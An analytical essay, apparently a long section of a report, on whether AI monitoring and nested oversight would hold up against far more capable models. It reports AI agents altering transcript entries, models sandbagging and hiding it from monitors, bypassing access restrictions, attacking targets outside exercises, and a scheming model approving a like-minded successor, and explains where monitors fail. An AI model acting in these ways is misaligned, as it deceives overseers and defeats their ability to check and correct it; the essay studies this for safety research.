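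The July incident offers some support for this reply. OpenAI has a reviewing model that checks certain actions before an agent carries them out. The company later tried this model on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary. Nobody had planned for hundreds of agents to work together, but the reviewer could still recognise many of their individual actions as dangerous, which suggests that a new strategy can consist mostly of familiar steps.

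The reply is weaker when no single step looks harmful. In the pricing system example, the monitor could see every rule and still not predict that together they would ruin small suppliers. A superintelligence that understood its monitor could look for harmful plans with no suspicious steps.

There may also be too many actions for anyone to check carefully. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, many of them millions of words long or more, and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and one described a plainly malicious action in misleadingly mild terms. METR could not rule out that some of them had lied. Küsters similarly argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, that being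 able to detect misconduct in one agent's record is not the same as raising an alarm in practice across millions of records.

A monitor also needs an accurate record of what the agent did. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries, which made it look as though an agent had run one command when it had run another. These alterations were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both could be right if the monitors use different records from the ones METR read, but neither report resolves the difference.

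This reply therefore works best when people can define the harm by a visible result, such as money leaving an account, and the agent can't change the records. Even a superintelligence might have few options under those conditions. If the harm is slow or indirect, or the agent can alter the records, a monitor may not recognise the attack.

### Whether the argument can be tested

The novelty argument seems able to dismiss any result. If a monitor caught all of three million attacks, a critic could still say that a superintelligence would try something else. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the company Mechanize, object to this kind of reasoning in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Their essay responds to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers can test their ideas only before an AI is powerful enough to kill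 everyone, and that those ideas must then work "after the gap, on the first try".

Barnett and colleagues agree that demanding evidence from an existing superintelligence would be unreasonable. But they ask for a theory that also makes predictions about earlier systems, because they regard a theory without such predictions as unfalsifiable in practice. They compare suspicion of well-behaved AI to suspicion that a coworker's homemade cookies are part of a plot to poison everyone, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence. They also expect new abilities to appear gradually, so they doubt that there will be a sharp line between before and after superintelligence. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that they expect safety research to succeed and are not arguing against it.

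Their objection is a good reply to anyone who claims that a superintelligence will certainly defeat its monitors. That claim predicts that w will be large, and being unable to rule it out is not a reason to believe it. But the novelty argument can be limited to a claim about the test, that it has not shown w to be small. Medical researchers who have tested a drug only on adults don't need a theory of how it might harm children to say that its safety for children is unknown. A developer who claims that no new attack could get past the monitor is also making a prediction that current tests can't check.

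The cookie example doesn't carry over well to monitoring. People trust a coworker's cookies because they have eaten food from other people for years and almost never been poisoned, and the coworker belongs to the same population. The rule of three works under those conditions, but no such record exists for superintelligences. A monitoring experiment also starts from the assumption of hostility and tests only whether anyone would notice it.

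Some evidence already supports the novelty argument. A commenter on the forum version of Barnett and colleagues' essay argues that people can already construct deceptive strategies that current models can't, and that this is reason enough to worry about more capable models. Like the real attacks on software, this gap suggests that the range of usable strategies grows with ability, at least up to the human level, but it doesn't show that monitors would miss the additional strategies.

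Experimenters could also test the argument, as Barnett and colleagues ask, by preparing a monitor with attacks from one generation of models and then running it on attacks from the next. For each new attack, they would record whether the earlier set contained any of its kind and whether the monitor missed it. Repeating this with each generation would give rough estimates of the share of attacks that are both new in kind and hard to catch. If that share stayed near zero for several generations, there would be less reason to expect trouble from the next one. If it kept rising, that would be the evidence for the novelty argument that its critics want.

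The similar strategies that Engels and colleagues found are weak evidence against a rising share, at least among models of early 2025 and before. The July incident is weak evidence for one, since a later generation did something its testers had not prepared for. Neither is an estimate of w. Even a long series of estimates would apply most directly to the next generation, and extending it to a superintelligence would mean assuming that the trend continued, as with the fitted curves.

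## How one model generation changed what monitors could read

Developers can check whether monitoring results from one generation of models hold for the next, though nobody can test a monitor against a superintelligence. OpenAI's research on written reasoning allows such a check because the company published its main results in December 2025 and March 2026, then ran many of the same tests on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The results had to hold across only nine months and a few releases, a far smaller gap than the one between these models and a superintelligence.

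Earlier work had given good reason to let weak monitors read a model's chain of thought. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) showed that GPT-4o could monitor the stronger o3-mini this way. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why it works. Models have to write out their reasoning to solve difficult tasks, and they struggle to keep information out of it even when told to. Both are facts about particular models and could change, which is why *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity".

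### The December tests

*Monitoring Monitorability*, summarised in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In each evaluation, an agent does a task, and a monitor then answers a question about what the agent did. In some tests, the experimenters add something to the task, such as a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether it influenced the answer. In others, the problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a property of the result that the experimenters can reliably check, such as whether the agent cheated on a programming task.

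The score, called g-mean², rewards a monitor for recognising both the cases that have the property and the cases that don't. In its basic form it multiplies the two success rates:

g-mean² = share of positive cases identified × share of negative cases cleared

A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. The score therefore accounts for false alarms, but it isn't a catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

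OpenAI had monitors of different strengths watch the same model, GPT-5 Thinking. More capable monitors generally did better, and monitors that could reason did better when they reasoned for longer. In a separate comparison with o4-mini as the agent, the monitor's score improved faster with extra reasoning when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers. OpenAI concluded that reading the chain of thought may be the more scalable approach.

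This result gives a trend, which an extrapolation needs, but the trend comes from increasing the monitor's effort while keeping the agent the same. It doesn't show what happens when the agent becomes more capable.

Other parts of the study did vary the agent. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. OpenAI also tracked two of its largest runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Monitorability rose early and then changed little. The company pointed out that these were only two data points and that much larger runs might still reduce monitorability.

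OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100. When a large model that reasoned briefly and a smaller one that reasoned at length were about equally capable, the smaller one was easier to monitor. OpenAI had reason to expect this, because a larger model does more computation for each word it writes, so more of its thinking can happen without appearing in the text. A developer could choose the smaller model and pay more to run it, a cost OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The company trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

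### Little control over written reasoning

In March 2026, OpenAI tested Korbak's second reason, that models struggle to keep things out of their reasoning. Its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes more than 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding certain words. A model's controllability is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of it.

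The 13 models tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Their reasoning often included a statement that they were breaking the instruction, and then continued to break it. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI also used a program to search for prompts that increase control. It found some, but they helped little with new kinds of instruction.

Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In one openly available model, training on mathematics cut the score by more than a factor of ten. These results gave reason to expect that control would remain low as developers did more such training. OpenAI considered control unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said it didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low. It proposed the test as an early warning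 and promised to publish the score for each new frontier model.

### What changed with Astra

The warning appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Because long chains of thought are harder to control, the company compared chains of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens (short pieces of text), or somewhat under a thousand words of English.

| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
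|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

UK AISI ran its own version of the test and found that Astra followed the instruction in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for its predecessor, Sol. The rates differ between the two tests, presumably because the samples were different, but both tests show a large increase.

Korbak's first reason also became weaker. UK AISI measured how well models solve competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. Sol could solve half of the problems that take a person about 3.6 minutes, while Astra could solve half of those that take 30.9 minutes. UK AISI cautions that Astra's figure may be too high, because Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

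A model with these abilities might not use them. OpenAI also ran its standard monitorability tests, in which nobody asks the model to hide anything. GPT-5.6 Sol monitored both Astra and another copy of Sol, so the comparison keeps the monitor fixed and makes the agent one generation stronger.

The monitor scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning when it read only the chain of thought, though the difference shrank as the reasoning got longer. It also generally scored lower on Astra when it could read everything, but it scored higher on Astra when it saw only actions and outputs.

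Most of the drop came from how little Astra writes. Its chains of thought are shorter than Sol's, more often empty, and often lack the evidence a monitor needs. Several of the differences nearly disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, but not in two tests, one about destructive actions and one about health questions. In those tests, something the experimenters had added changed Astra's answers, but Astra gave a plausible justification in its reasoning that seemed unrelated to the addition.

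Astra's better scores for actions overstate the improvement. In one test, OpenAI found that Astra scored higher because it was worse than Sol at concealing a violation that both models committed. In two others, the difference came mostly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. Only two tests showed a real improvement. In those, Astra's final answers mentioned what had influenced them more often than Sol's did.

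### Tests in which OpenAI asked for evasion

A second set of tests measured what Astra can do when someone instructs it to misbehave. These tests do not show how often it would misbehave unprompted. The table gives the share of Astra's successful misbehaviour that monitors caught.

| Instruction to Astra | Monitor reads only the reasoning | Monitor reads everything |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a planted target | 100% | 100% |
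| Attack a planted target and evade the monitor | much lower | 100% |
| Do badly on a multiple-choice test and evade the monitor | under 11% | close to 0% |
| Do badly on programming tasks and evade the monitor | 0% | 2.1% |

In the first two rows, seeing Astra's actions fully made up for what the monitor lost when the reasoning became uninformative. An attack on a computer system leaves commands in the record, and the monitor could recognise them without the model explaining them.

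A model that fails on purpose leaves no such commands, so its reasoning may contain the only evidence. A monitor that read Sol's reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate wrong answers on the multiple-choice test, even when OpenAI had told Sol to evade detection. The same kind of monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret.

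The low figures in the right-hand column come from the first layer of OpenAI's everyday monitoring system, which wasn't built to look for deliberate failure. On the multiple-choice test, that layer also missed almost all of Sol's deliberate failures, even when nobody had told Sol to evade anything. That weakness existed before Astra, so only the fall from nearly 100% to under 11% reflects the change of generation.

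In the planted-target test, OpenAI also tried telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning, without asking it to evade the monitor. The reasoning-only monitor's catch rate fell well below 100%. This is still a prompted test, because OpenAI had instructed Astra to attack. But a model in real use may well know or assume that someone is monitoring it, so the 100% in the first row may be too optimistic. In the tests of deliberate failure, merely mentioning the monitor made little difference.

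The results also depended on how many false alarms the monitor was allowed to raise. OpenAI tested sabotage within a copy of its own systems, using one monitor that read everything and was designed to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. Astra almost never got past it. The company's everyday system, which determines when to alert its security team, sometimes failed to give the sabotage the highest priority. The everyday system's result is the better guide to how monitoring works in practice, because a monitor in actual use must keep false alarms rare.

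One limit on Astra's ability to evade monitors did hold. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve mathematics problems during a programming task, using problems it couldn't solve without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that could read everything detected this every time. OpenAI therefore believes that Astra can't hide complex reasoning in text that appears to be about something else. But the monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant mathematics, and one that doesn't know what to look for might do worse. The result also doesn't rule out that a model could write out the ordinary parts of a harmful plan and leave out the incriminating part, if that part were easy enough to work out without writing.

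UK AISI's independent check was incomplete. It ran four question-answering tests but could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. It did not directly test whether Astra evades monitors, and it makes no claim about the model's overall monitorability. It found that the summaries of Astra's reasoning available to outside users were sometimes missing, in up to 80% of cases on long simulated tasks, so anyone outside OpenAI who relied on them would have had even less to read.

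### Better behaved, or harder to read

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the drop in monitorability among the most important facts about the launch. The company released Astra anyway, mainly because it considers Astra better aligned than Sol. A better aligned model more reliably does what people intend, so a monitor has less misbehavior to catch.

Part of the evidence comes from a simulation in which both models continued 54,218 real tasks from OpenAI's staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But it relied on the models' chains of thought, so it may have missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. If it caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 37% of Astra's, each model would have had about 91 real cases, and Astra would be no improvement. There is no evidence that the catch rates differed by that much on these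 tasks. Still, a drop in monitorability makes any comparison that depends on monitoring harder to trust.

Other tests measured what the models did. OpenAI placed a forbidden shortcut near some extremely difficult security problems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. When a warning or access restriction blocked a task, Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These results don't depend on readable reasoning, so they are better evidence of an improvement.

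They do depend on Astra behaving the same way when it doesn't think it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples at one high level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence either way. UK AISI also found misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests had not brought out. In simulated security exercises that did not specify whether internet use was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that these exercises were simulations, so it's unclear whether it would have attacked real targets.

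Astra may therefore be both better behaved than Sol and harder to read. In a monitoring experiment, researchers assume the model is hostile, so only how hard it is to read matters.

### Three explanations for the drop

OpenAI mainly blames greater capability. In its data, models that are better at doing tasks without writing any reasoning also have more control over their chain of thought. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Two of the three causes he gives concern capability. Models are getting better at thinking about and manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them more capable even when they write no reasoning.

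Pachocki's third cause is that a model's reasoning is becoming harder to separate from the text that developers supervise. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what a model writes in its chain of thought, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. But models increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. In the system card, OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or punish Astra's reasoning directly, but this does not rule out indirect effects from supervising the messages.

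Others suspected Astra's architecture. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, describes recurrent depth, a technique OpenAI used in part of the model. A conventional model passes each token through its layers once, then feeds the text it writes back in for the next step. With recurrent depth, the model passes its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times before writing anything, so it can do more thinking that no monitor can read.

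After the first press report, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if it was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki then responded to the report, saying that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique and that the difficulties he expected for monitoring did not depend on architecture. Peter Wildeford of the think tank AI Policy Network called the technique "potentially reckless". But several experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, raised this concern in response to Pachocki's statement and called for an industry standard. None of these critics presented measurements showing that recurrent depth had caused Astra's drop.

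None of these explanations fits the evidence perfectly. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. Architecture normally stays the same during such training, so it can't explain the increase by itself, although it might have made the increase possible. Greater capability alone doesn't easily explain the increase either, because reinforcement learning also makes models more capable, yet it reduced control in the March study. Perhaps capability starts to increase control only above some level, or perhaps OpenAI changed something else about the training.

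The cleanest test would be to train two versions of Astra that differ only in recurrent depth and compare how well they control their reasoning. Only OpenAI could do this, and training a frontier model twice would be very expensive. The claim that architecture was not responsible rests on OpenAI's investigation, which the company says is still under way.

The cause matters for extrapolation. If the cause was the training methods or the architecture, developers could reverse the change or decide not to take it further. If it was greater capability, every developer should expect the same change, and monitors would probably have the least to read when watching a superintelligence.

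### Which of the earlier results held

In March, the highest controllability score of any model was 15.4%, but within six months a model was following most such instructions at moderate lengths of reasoning. The effect of reinforcement learning on controllability also reversed. The December finding that monitorability changed little during training is harder to judge, because OpenAI had limited it to the scale of training at the time and warned about larger runs. It may still be true of the two runs it described, but it poorly predicted Astra's monitorability.

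Several other results held. Astra was easier to monitor when it reasoned for longer, and longer reasoning was harder to control. In ordinary tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions. As expected, more capable models also did more thinking without writing it down.

Most of the results that held had an explanation. More reasoning gives a monitor more evidence and the model more text to control, and a larger model can do more computation between one word and the next. The trend that reversed, in which reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their reasoning, had no good explanation. One case can't establish a rule, but it supports giving more weight to a trend with a known cause than to one that researchers have only observed.

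Even with the right measurements, it would have been hard to predict Astra's score just one release ahead. Suppose a forecaster had known only the length-matched scores for GPT-5.5 Thinking and Sol, 1.7% and 16.1%. A straight line through them gives 30.5% for the next model. The curve that Engels and colleagues used for win rates is based on odds instead. The odds of following an instruction had risen about elevenfold, and another elevenfold rise gives 68%. Based on the March finding about reinforcement learning, the forecaster would have expected a fall. The odds-based forecast was closest to the actual score of 60.9%, but the forecaster would have had no strong reason to choose it.

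Extrapolating to a superintelligence would involve many such steps. If the time horizon for mathematics without written reasoning grew by the same factor in each of the next two generations, it would go from half an hour to about 38 hours. That forecast could easily be wrong, for the same reasons the earlier ones were. But a weak monitor's best results depend on the watched model writing down what the monitor needs to know, and those results can't be assumed to hold for a superintelligence without some reason to think it would still need to write its reasoning down.

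Results for monitors that read actions have a better chance of carrying over, since they held up across this change of generation and rely less on the model's cooperation. But they cover only harm that is visible in the actions and that the monitor can recognise there. An attack on a planted target met both conditions, while deliberate failure on a test did not. A developer who uses such tests to decide whether a more capable model is safe could therefore be misled by deliberate failures that its monitors miss.

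## Whether many small steps can replace one large extrapolation

Predicting how a monitor will perform against the next release is already hard, so a forecast for a superintelligence many releases away deserves little trust. A developer may not need that forecast if each model can be used to verify that the next, slightly stronger one is trustworthy. Each overseer would then face only a narrow capability gap, the kind that experimenters have tested.

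Nested oversight, which Google DeepMind's plan calls bootstrapping, would start with a model that people trust because they can still check its work. That model would monitor a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model proved trustworthy, it would monitor the next, and so on up to superintelligence.

In some versions, AI systems also build their successors. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that systems about as capable as human researchers might begin by building a slightly more capable system that they can still trust. Their first problem would then be much like the one people face now. In the recorded debate *Will we get alignment by default with Adrià Garriga Alonso*, Garriga Alonso, an alignment researcher, argues that each generation of AI could help align the next, all the way to superintelligence.

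Supporters sometimes compare the plan to mathematical induction, which proves that a statement holds for every whole number by showing that it holds for 1 and that, if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next. The second part of the proof covers every step without exception. A monitoring experiment gives weaker support because it covers only a few steps and its success rate is below 100%. The plan therefore depends on how quickly the failures add up and on whether untested steps go as well as tested ones.

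### Success as a product of steps

Engels and colleagues worked out how the failures add up in their oversight games. They divide the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final opponent into n equal steps. The first overseer plays an opponent one step above it. An overseer as capable as that opponent then plays one a step higher, and so on. The chain succeeds only if the overseer wins every game:

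chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p comes from the Elo formula. If overseers and opponents both gain one task point for each point of general ability, every game in the chain is equally hard, and the product becomes:

chance of success = [1 + 10^((D − g + g/n)/400)]^(−n)

Here g is the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final opponent, and D is the final opponent's lead in task rating. Suppose g is 400 and D is 0, so the first overseer is as good at the task as the final opponent.

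| Steps | Overseer's lead in each game | Success in each game | Success of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 267 points | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 300 points | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 360 points | 88.8% | 30.6% |

Two steps work best. Extra steps make each game easier, but only up to a point, because the overseer would lose one game in 11 even against an opponent of its own general ability. Beyond two steps, the risk of losing one of the added games outweighs the benefit of easier opponents.

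If the overseer starts 400 task points behind the final opponent, it is only evenly matched with opponents of its own general ability. A single step then succeeds 9.1% of the time. With two steps, the overseer wins each game 24% of the time but must win both, so the chance of success falls to 5.8%. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when the two sides are evenly matched at equal general ability, and their calculations suggest the same holds whenever the opponent has the advantage.

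A chain can help a great deal if the overseer has a large advantage over equally capable opponents. Suppose the final opponent is 1,500 points ahead in general ability and 520 ahead at the task. A single step would succeed about 5% of the time. But this overseer leads an opponent of its own general ability by 980 task points. With nine steps, each step would succeed 99.1% of the time and the whole chain 92% of the time. As the overseer's advantage grows, the best step size approaches 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, well within the 274-point range the team tested.

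The proposal therefore depends heavily on how well an overseer does against an opponent no more capable than itself. Experimenters can measure this today, but the overseer's advantage would have to persist at every capability level above that of the models they measure.

Engels and colleagues then put the fitted lines from their four games into the formula and chose the best number of steps for each game.

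| Game | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The 51.7% in Debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. In the other games, the chain fails around nine times in ten, even with the best number of steps. The estimated success rates generally fall further as the final opponent gets stronger. In Backdoor Code, two steps work best over a limited range of gaps. Beyond that range, a single step is best, because the opponents' skill rises faster than the overseers' and eventually overtakes it.

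The team never ran a chain, so these figures are extrapolated from single games. The projected results are poor even though they assume that no rating levels off, an assumption that favours the chain in most of these games.

### How small failure rates add up

A developer might find a much better method than any of these games. But even if each step succeeded 95% of the time, a chain of ten steps would succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

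| Success at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite an American safety standard that requires a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage to stay below one in 10,000 a year. For a ten-step chain to fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts, each step could fail only about once in 100,000. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300,000 independent trials at each step, with no failures, to have 95% confidence in that rate. The trials would also have to include the attacks that the next model would actually use.

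A developer may also have to repeat the whole process. If each repetition carries a risk p of losing control permanently, and repetitions are τ apart, Engels and colleagues calculate a half-life for control, the time after which the chance of still having it drops to 50%:

half-life = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

If p is 5%, the half-life is about 13.5 repetitions. That is almost seven years if they happen every six months, or just over a year if they happen every month.

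The calculation assumes that every model in the chain is hostile, which understates the chance of success. Suppose each new model has a 20% chance of scheming and its overseer would catch 75% of schemers. Only 5% of steps would let a schemer through, so even a fairly mediocre monitor would give a 95% success rate per step. Training that makes schemers rarer would improve the chain as much as better monitoring. Nobody knows the real chance that a model is scheming, though, and it could be higher for later models in the chain.

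### What a clean record is worth

In the formula, the overseer succeeds by winning a game against an opponent that is trying to beat it. In a real chain, a developer would promote a model because its monitor had found nothing wrong, and the strength of that evidence depends on how a scheming model would have behaved during the trial.

In the earlier example, the chance of scheming was 20%. If a schemer would have misbehaved and the monitor would have caught it 80% of the time, a clean record lowers that chance to about 5%. If the monitor would have caught it only 20% of the time, the chance drops to about 17%. If a schemer would have behaved perfectly until it had the monitor's job, the chance stays at 20%, however good the monitor is. A catch rate measured on models that experimenters told to misbehave does not show which of these cases applies.

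A scheming model that passes its monitor's check then decides which model passes next. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has argued that a misaligned model could be dangerous long before it could seize power, because its developer would probably use it to design its successor, and it could make that successor pursue its own aims instead of the developer's. In a chain of monitors, a schemer might only need to approve a successor that already shared its aims. Every later monitor could then report no problems, and the developer would see the same reports as if every step had succeeded.

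One safeguard is to keep using the older monitors, so that no model's approval depends only on its immediate predecessor. But older monitors face wider gaps. If each step is 100 points, the monitor in the earlier example, whose opponents never level off, would win only 1% of the time against a model ten steps above it.

### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the success rates seems to require that the steps be independent, and Engels and colleagues warn that dependence between real steps could make errors either compound or shrink. The effect can be large. Take ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time:

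- If one blind spot accounts for every failure, so that all ten steps fail together or none does, the chain succeeds 95% of the time.
- If the steps are independent, it succeeds 60% of the time.
- If no two steps ever fail together, it succeeds only 50% of the time.

If the monitors share a blind spot, the chain is therefore more likely to remain unbroken. But when it does fail, it fails at the first step, and the later monitors miss the failure because they have the same blind spot.

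A developer doesn't need to assume that the steps are independent if each step is reliable enough whatever happened at the earlier ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* similarly requires the limit on each check's error to hold after every possible history of the conversation, because a model's answers can influence which questions come next. If each step in a chain of ten monitors succeeded at least 95% of the time whatever had happened at the earlier, successful steps, the whole chain would succeed at least about 60% of the time.

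That condition is hard to meet, because earlier models in the chain might write the later monitors' instructions, choose the tests or help train the models under test. Experimenters usually measure catch rates using a monitor and an agent that had no part in making each other, and the rate could be quite different for a pair with a shared history.

### Time to check each model

Smaller steps mean more checks. A developer that divides a year's progress into two steps can spend six months on each check, but with 12 steps it has only a month for each. If automated research compressed that year's progress into three months, each of the 12 checks could take only about a week.

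In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger strongly supports having AI systems do alignment research, but warns that they might need a while to solve the hardest problems, and companies racing each other might not have that long. The same pressure would apply to checks on each model, since a developer could slow down to finish the checks but its competitors might not.

Training could supply some of the small steps without any extra models. A new model starts training less capable than its finished predecessor and overtakes it later, so the predecessor could inspect saved versions along the way. The developer could make the capability gap at each inspection as small as it liked. But each inspection takes time, and a model that passes keeps changing as training continues, so it would need to be inspected again.

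Developers have little practical experience from which to estimate how long a step would take. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols, such as debate, in production, and no known research on how people could oversee the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce. Developers do use AI systems to monitor their agents' everyday work, but catching a harmful action during a task is a smaller job than deciding whether a model is fit to judge its successor.

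### Whether the gaps stay small

A supporter of the chain argued, in reply to Hubinger's post, that each new model would be only slightly smarter than the last. Hubinger answered that progress is smooth but exponential, so the gap between one model and the next keeps growing. If he is right, each step is harder than the one before, and good results at early steps overstate how well later ones will go.

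Another commenter, who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, asked what units Hubinger was using, because exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chatbot Arena scores and the Epoch index have both risen roughly linearly, and because companies now release models more often, the gain per release may even have shrunk. Hubinger pointed to METR's time horizons and AI revenue, which have both grown exponentially, but agreed that it is tricky to infer the difficulty of oversight from such figures.

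The scores alone can't determine which scale to use. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that a model whose chance of beating someone on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88% has not gained two equal amounts of mathematical ability. The distances on the Epoch index, like those on an IQ scale, depend on modelling assumptions. Progress can also speed up on a fixed scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures around 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, though it cautions that this may apply mainly to programming and mathematics.

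A developer can avoid the problem of units by having each generation of models monitor the next, at the same false-alarm rate, and checking whether the catch rate falls from one pair to the next. In METR's tests, agents escaped notice more often as the ratio of their time horizon to the monitor's increased. If that ratio is what matters, steady exponential growth in time horizons wouldn't lower the catch rate, because the ratio between models released a year apart would stay the same. The drop in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is a warning, but the same monitor watched both models, so the drop doesn't show how successive pairs compare.

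Later steps may be harder even if the gap in general ability stays the same. Suppose each step covers 100 points of general ability, and the first overseer leads an opponent of equal general ability by 400 task points. The table shows the overseer's success at each step, depending on how many task points each side gains per point of general ability.

| Step | Overseers gain 1, opponents 2 | Both gain 1 | Overseers gain 2, opponents 1 |
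|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 64% | 85% | 91% |
| 3 | 50% | 85% | 95% |
| 4 | 36% | 85% | 97% |
| 5 | 24% | 85% | 98% |
| Whole chain | 2% | 44% | 70% |

A developer who had tested only the first step would see 76% or 85% and have little idea which column applied. In the tests by Engels and colleagues, Backdoor Code was most like the left-hand column, and the other games were more like the right-hand one. The developer would need results from several steps to tell whether the chain got stronger or weaker at higher levels of ability.

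People can also check the results of the steps that experimenters can test now, which they would not be able to do for later steps. In his post, Hubinger writes that people can still understand what current models do by reading it, although they may want help with long transcripts. Somebody can therefore find and correct a monitor's mistakes. He expects this to fail for systems smarter than their human overseers. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike describes current alignment work as "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman.

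Higher up the chain, a monitor and the model it watches could be very close in ability while both far exceed any person. Nobody could then plant something harmful at that level or judge whether the monitor's verdict was right. Applying today's results there is therefore still an extrapolation, even though the gap between monitor and model is the same size.

Hubinger's partial answer is to rehearse on models that researchers have deliberately given known flaws. For nested oversight, a developer could build a chain of weak models, let each judge the next, and keep people from intervening until the last model had passed. People could then check every verdict. This could be done with existing models and would directly measure how errors build up, including those from a shared history. It would not show whether the steps become harder once people can no longer check them.

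### Whether failures along the way would help

The product formula treats any failed step as the end of the chain. But if people notice a failure in time, they can repair the monitor and repeat the step. Suppose 5% of steps fail, but people catch and repair four out of five failures. Then only 1% of steps fail permanently, and a ten-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 60%. The chain's value therefore depends on how many failures people could notice and survive.

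In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Clara Collier rejects their view that alignment must work on the first try. She argues that people will have more than one attempt if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She thinks the claim of a single attempt requires a break in progress so sharp that studying existing systems teaches people nothing about superintelligence. Yudkowsky has denied that his argument depends on a sudden jump.

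In a later exchange about the review, Collier clarified that she thinks people might be fine because progress is gradual, not that they definitely will be. She also questioned whether every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world, because some of the necessary work, such as developing new biological technology, might require slow physical experiments however intelligent the system was. She expects a wide range of systems that surpass human experts but couldn't defeat humanity alone. The outcome with those systems would depend on how people and other AI systems responded.

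Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, also expects failures to grow as models become more capable. He finds it unlikely that a model would hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks, and he notes that if many copies of a model tried to escape, some would probably get caught. He does not assume that people would make good use of these warnings, and if a catastrophe happens, he expects it to come after many missed chances to prevent it.

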